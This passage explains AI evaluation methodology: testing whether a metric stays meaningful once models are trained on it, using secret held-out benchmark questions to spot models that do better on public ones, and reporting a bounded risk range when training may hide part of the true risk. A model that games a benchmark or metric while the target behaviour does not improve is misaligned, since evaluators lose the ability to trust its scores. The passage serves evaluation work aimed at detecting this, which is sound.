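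A metric can remain useful after models are trained on it. If the score reflects something that causes good behaviour, raising the score by strengthening that cause should improve the target too. Correlations among existing models can't show whether this happens, just as they can't distinguish a confounder from a mediator. To test it, an evaluator could train one of two identical models to score well on the metric, then compare the two on the target. An evaluator can also keep some benchmark questions secret and look for models that do much better on the public ones.

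Until such evidence exists, she can follow Manski's advice to report a range based on assumptions she can defend. If the formula gives a risk of 4% and she thinks training could have hidden up to half of the true risk, the risk is between 4% and 8%. At a threshold of 10%, she would make the same choice anywhere in that range. If the formula gives 7%, the range is 7% to 14%, which includes the threshold, so she needs to measure the target directly.
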